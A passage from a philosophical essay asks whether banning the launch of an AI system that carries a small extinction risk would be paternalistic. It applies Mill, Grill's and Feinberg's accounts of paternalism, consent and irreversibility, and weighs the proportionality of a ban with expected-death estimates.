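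After the launch, the result depends on whether anyone can still stop the system. If someone can, the people who keep it running choose to do so each day. A woman who agreed at 25 and objects at 40 is objecting to what they are doing now, and her earlier agreement does not entitle them to keep endangering her. They may have given up other plans because they relied on her agreement, and she may owe them something for that, but she does not owe them her life.

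If nobody can stop the system, she is more like a skydiver who regrets the jump on the way down. The skydiver's regret does not make the jump any less her own affair. Consent has to be valid when a person commits herself, and she knew when she jumped that she could not climb back into the plane. An irreversible risk can therefore be self-regarding.

But a parachute jump lasts a few minutes, and the jumper hardly changes in that time. An AI system might endanger people for decades, while their values and circumstances change. Jonas observed that the effects of technology build on one another, so people who act later face a situation quite unlike the first people's. A woman who agreed to the risk at 25 might know at 40 of dangers that nobody had thought of when she agreed.

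A society can release a man from a slavery contract by refusing to enforce it, even years after he signed, but it cannot release anyone from a system that nobody can switch off. If Mill was right that people should not be able to sign away every later chance to refuse, they need protection before the system is launched, for instance a rule that it must always be possible to stop. If each of 6 billion people were entitled to stop it, one of them would probably do so before long.

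## Is it paternalistic to stop someone taking the risk?

Suppose a government forbids a company to launch an AI system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A woman who understands the danger and wants the product anyway may feel that the ban is paternalistic. If she is right, Mill would take her side, because he denied that a person's own good can justify compelling them. But the ban also affects billions of other people, and it may be paternalistic towards her without being paternalistic towards them.

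### Brawlers and punchers

Philosophers usually ask whether an act or a law is paternalistic. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, preferred to ask whether it is paternalistic towards each person affected. On his account, an interference is paternalistic towards a person only if it restricts that person, against their will, for their own benefit. A speed limit protects pedestrians who never drive, but it is not paternalistic towards them because it does not restrict them. A safety standard for chainsaws restricts and protects every buyer, but it is paternalistic only towards buyers who oppose it.

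The benefit to a person must also come from restricting that same person. Grill explained this with two kinds of fight. In one, two supporters of rival sports clubs want to fight each other in the street. They take pride in risking injury for their team, so the danger is part of what they want. Anyone who pulls them apart for their own good acts paternalistically towards both.

In the other case, three people each want to punch a different person: A is after B, B is after C, and C is after A. Each would accept being punched in order to hit their target. If a passer-by keeps them apart, all three escape injury and all three may object. But A escapes because the passer-by holds back C, and holding back A does not benefit A. Since nobody benefits from the restraint on himself, Grill concluded that the passer-by is not acting paternalistically.

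The number of people makes no difference. If two people each wanted to hurt the other and merely tolerated the danger to themselves, separating them would not be paternalistic either. The source of the danger matters, though. A climber who cares only about the view also merely tolerates the danger, but the only way to protect her is to hold her back, so doing that for her own good is paternalistic.

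### Whom the law restricts and whom it protects

The table applies Grill's test to the law against the launch.

| Person | Does the law restrict them? | Does it protect them? | Do they object? | Is it paternalistic towards them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes, from their own act | Usually | Only if lawmakers act for the developer's sake |
| A customer who accepts the risk to get the product | Yes, she loses the product | Yes, by restraining the developer | Yes | Disputed |
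| A customer who objects to the risk | Yes, she loses the product | Yes | No | No |
| A bystander | No | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Someone who values the danger itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if lawmakers act for that person's sake |

In a catastrophe, the developer's founders and staff would die with everyone else, killed by their own act. Lawmakers who stopped the launch to save them from themselves would be acting paternalistically. But if the company has 5,000 staff, they account for only 50 of the 80 million expected deaths. The other expected deaths give lawmakers ample reason to act.

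Members of a parliament rarely all have the same reason for passing a law. One may vote to protect the public, another to save the founders from their own folly, and a third to please her party. Grill noted that philosophers disagree about whether a law counts as paternalistic when concern for the people it restricts is any one of the reasons for it, or only when it is the main or sole reason. On the first view, one legislator's concern for the founders might make the whole law paternalistic. Grill preferred to call particular reasons paternalistic instead of whole laws. This fits Mill's principle, which rejects a kind of reason for compulsion. One can set aside every reason that concerns the good of the people restricted and ask whether the remaining reasons are good enough to justify the law.

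Some developers might welcome the law. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain why Gerald Dworkin did not think that limits on working hours were paternalistic. In their example, two workers each get a payoff of 5 if both refuse to work more than 40 hours a week, and 2 if neither refuses. If only one refuses, that worker gets 1 and the other gets 6. Each does better by accepting long hours whatever the other does, so they need a rule that binds them both. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, describes the race to build AI as the same kind of dilemma. A company in that race could want a law that stopped it and all its rivals, but object to one that stopped it alone.

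### The customer who accepts the risk

The willing customer has the best claim that the law is paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) classifies a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic, even though it restrains only the manufacturers, because smokers consent to the harm. It does not classify a ban on polluting the air as paternalistic. Mill similarly objected to some restrictions on trade because they infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's.

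A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a smoker cigarettes protects that smoker's lungs, but if an AI company refused to sell one customer a subscription, her risk of dying in an extinction would barely change. She is safe only if someone restrains the developer, just as A is safe only if someone restrains C. She also tolerates the danger only to get something else. On Grill's account, therefore, the law is not paternalistic towards her.

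Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, would probably have disagreed. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he followed an old legal maxim that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it. He used the term "indirect paternalism" for protecting people from a danger they want, or are merely willing to face, by stopping someone else from exposing them to it. By this definition, a law passed solely to protect willing customers would be paternalistic, and so would keeping the three punchers apart for their own good. Grill also thought his distinction probably applies only when the other agent causes the danger intentionally. A developer may know about a risk of extinction without intending it.

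Feinberg's definition fits Mill better, because Mill's consent clause applies whether people want a danger for its own sake or accept it for the sake of something else. If everyone alive accepted the risk to get the product, Grill's test would imply that a ban was not paternalistic, even though it protected nobody who was unwilling. But as long as some people object, lawmakers can act for their sake, and the choice between the two definitions makes no practical difference. It also makes no difference if the developer has lied about the danger, because a customer who agreed to a 1% risk has not agreed to a 20% risk, and lawmakers may protect her from it under either definition.

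A few people might value the danger itself. Someone might think that a species should live boldly and be proud to share the risk. Someone else might refuse on principle to let any government protect him. Grill counted interference with people so committed to self-reliance as paternalism, since the lack of protection is part of what they want. A ban adopted for their sake would be paternalistic towards them. But a ban adopted to protect other people need not be, just as passengers in a crowded lift could stop two people fighting without caring whether either fighter got hurt.

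### Laws for a willing majority

A government might defend the ban more simply, by pointing out that most people want it. In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, Grill compared three well-known versions of this defence. Richard Arneson (1980) imagined people who would fight a duel to save their honour if challenged, but would much rather live where nobody issues challenges. Arneson thought that banning duels because of these people's wishes is not paternalistic, even if a few would-be duellists oppose the ban. Gerald Dworkin (1983) said the same about adding fluoride to drinking water, because most people want it to protect their own teeth.

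Feinberg (1986) agreed, using food safety as an example. A few shoppers might accept a small risk of cancer for brighter strawberries, but a ban on a dangerous red dye is not paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the many who want safe food. He thought that calling such a law paternalistic towards some shoppers and not others was an "unnecessary relativizing" of the concept.

The customer who objects to the AI risk resembles one of Arneson's duellists. She might buy the new system if her colleagues had it, but would rather nobody had it. If most people shared her view and lawmakers banned the launch for that majority's sake, the ban would not be paternalistic according to Arneson, Dworkin or Feinberg, even towards customers who wanted the launch.

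Feinberg added, however, that a ban begins to look paternalistic if the government could easily satisfy both groups. Shops could perhaps sell the dyed strawberries under a clear label to people who want them. No government can limit a risk of extinction to the people willing to take it, so his defence works better for the AI law than for the strawberry ban.

Grill objected to this willing-majority view, arguing that lawmakers' motives may affect what we think of the lawmakers but do not settle whether a law is justified. A politician could pass a good law to win a bet. The view also assumes that each law has one purpose, either to benefit the people who consent or to benefit those who do not, which prevents us from asking how much weight each group deserves. Finally, it leaves out the minority's loss of liberty. Grill cites Norman Daniels's point that libertarians regard a minority's autonomy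 as a right that a majority cannot suspend at will.

In his 2018 chapter, he adds that a 50% cut-off seems arbitrary, and that altruistic supporters are as much of a problem here as they were for group consent. He also gives the example of a ban on a rare and dangerous drug. The majority welcome the ban because it slightly reduces their already tiny risk of coming across the drug, but its main effect is to keep the drug from a minority of likely users who want it. The willing-majority view would classify this ban as not paternalistic, which seems wrong.

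The drug example has less force against a ban on an extinction risk, because the ban protects its supporters and opponents from the same danger. People can therefore support it for their own safety, not out of concern for reckless strangers. But Grill's point about liberty still holds, because outvoting the willing customer does not remove her loss of liberty. The better answer to her is that the launch would endanger people who have not agreed to it, and this objection applies however many of them there are.

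### When nearly everyone wants the launch

Now suppose, leaving children aside for the moment, that all but 6,000 of the world's 6 billion adults want the launch, and a government stops it to protect the 6,000. The government cannot justify this by saying that most adults want the launch stopped, because most want it to go ahead.

There is a good case that stopping someone from taking the risk is ordinary prevention of harm to others. Imagine that a factory plans to release a gas with a 1% chance of killing everyone in a village of 6,000, and the villagers object. A government that stopped the release would be protecting the villagers from the factory. If the factory had many customers, that might be a reason to allow the release, but it would not make the villagers' safety a private matter for the customers.

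Human rights law may also support the 6,000. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the right to life obliges states to act against grave, large-scale threats to life even when the science is uncertain, and that AI is such a threat. It acknowledges that the international human rights system has not yet addressed AI as an existential risk, so this reading of the law is not settled. But if every person has a right to life, a dissenter's right is no weaker because her neighbours are willing to take the risk.

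The majority could reply that exposing someone to a risk does not always wrong them. Smith notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) that many philosophers believe in a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to define it precisely run into notorious puzzles. Drivers endanger pedestrians without their consent, yet few people think every car journey violates the pedestrians' rights. Perhaps only an unreasonable risk violates rights, and perhaps a 1% risk is reasonable if it brings great benefits to 6 billion people. In that case, the government would be protecting the 6,000 from something that did not wrong them.

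The majority could also point out how much they would lose by protecting the 6,000. If each supporter expects to gain five years of life from better medicine, and a 1% risk takes an average of 0.4 years from someone with 40 years left, each expects a net gain of 4.6 years. The ban would deprive supporters of nearly 28 billion years in total, while saving the 6,000 an average of 0.4 years each, or 2,400 years altogether. Even if we counted the full 40 years that each of the 6,000 could lose, the total would be only 240,000. Many of the people who lost years because of the ban would be patients who had harmed nobody. Grill called the effect of a restriction on such people a sort of collateral damage and thought we must count it against the restriction.

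The majority could also argue from an example of Feinberg's. He imagined settlers under siege who need every person to hold off the attack. One of them, bored and depressed, says he will kill himself because his life is his own. Feinberg thought he was wrong about that, because the others could die without his help. If humanity faced a plague that only the new system could stop, people who blocked the launch might be in a similar position. Without such an emergency the comparison is weaker, because blocking the launch would deny supporters an improvement they had hoped for, without leaving them to an attacker.

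These replies may show that the government should allow the launch, but they do not show that stopping it would be paternalistic. The government can accept that the gamble is an excellent one for each of the 6 billion supporters and still say that they may not make the 6,000 take part. The supporters would have to answer that protecting so few people would require giving up too much, which is an argument about other-regarding conduct.

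In the real case, about 2 billion people are children under 15, who cannot consent. A 1% risk means 20 million expected deaths among them. Even if all but 6,000 adults favoured the launch, a government that stopped it would be protecting about a quarter of humanity from a risk they had not consented to.

### What would make a ban proportionate

A ban that is not paternalistic may still be bad. As Feinberg wrote in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, few people would deny that preventing harm or an unreasonable risk of harm to others is a relevant reason for a criminal prohibition, but some deny it is sufficient. Lawmakers also have to consider how likely the harm is, what people would lose, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

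Suppose a ban delays a system's launch by two years, and in that time researchers reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. The delay prevents 40 million expected deaths. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people will die in those two years. If the system would have saved nearly a third of them, the delay leads to as many deaths as it prevents. If the delay instead reduces the risk from 10% to 5%, it prevents 400 million expected deaths, far more than the 124 million the system could have prevented by ending all other deaths on the day of its launch.

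Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a ban could also deprive humanity of protection, because advanced AI could quickly produce vaccines against new diseases and might help prevent asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation. If a system would remove more extinction risk than it added, stopping it would endanger the people the government wanted to protect. But a ban on superintelligence need not cover every system that can design a vaccine, so lawmakers should count only the benefits that weaker AI could not provide.

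Supporters of a ban concede that it would have drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a detailed proposal and acknowledges that it would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak sensitive information. The agreement would also create some openings for authoritarian power, although according to the paper the present course is more dangerous in that respect. Mill would have wanted to limit an inspector's power to search any data centre for forbidden research.

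A ban with conditions for lifting it is also easier to justify than a permanent one. In a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, one signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence called it common sense to prevent superintelligence outright until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. But if nobody specifies how much agreement is enough, such a ban could last indefinitely, and the losses it causes would grow every year.

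Mill proposed labelling poisons so that buyers would know the danger and could decide for themselves. A label on an AI system would inform its customers without making anyone else safer, so a milder alternative to a ban would have to reduce the danger itself. Independent inspections, a limit on what the system can do, or a reliable way to switch it off might achieve this. A ban would be excessive if such measures could easily cut the risk from 1% to one in a trillion, but it might be the mildest measure that worked if nobody knew how to make the system safer.
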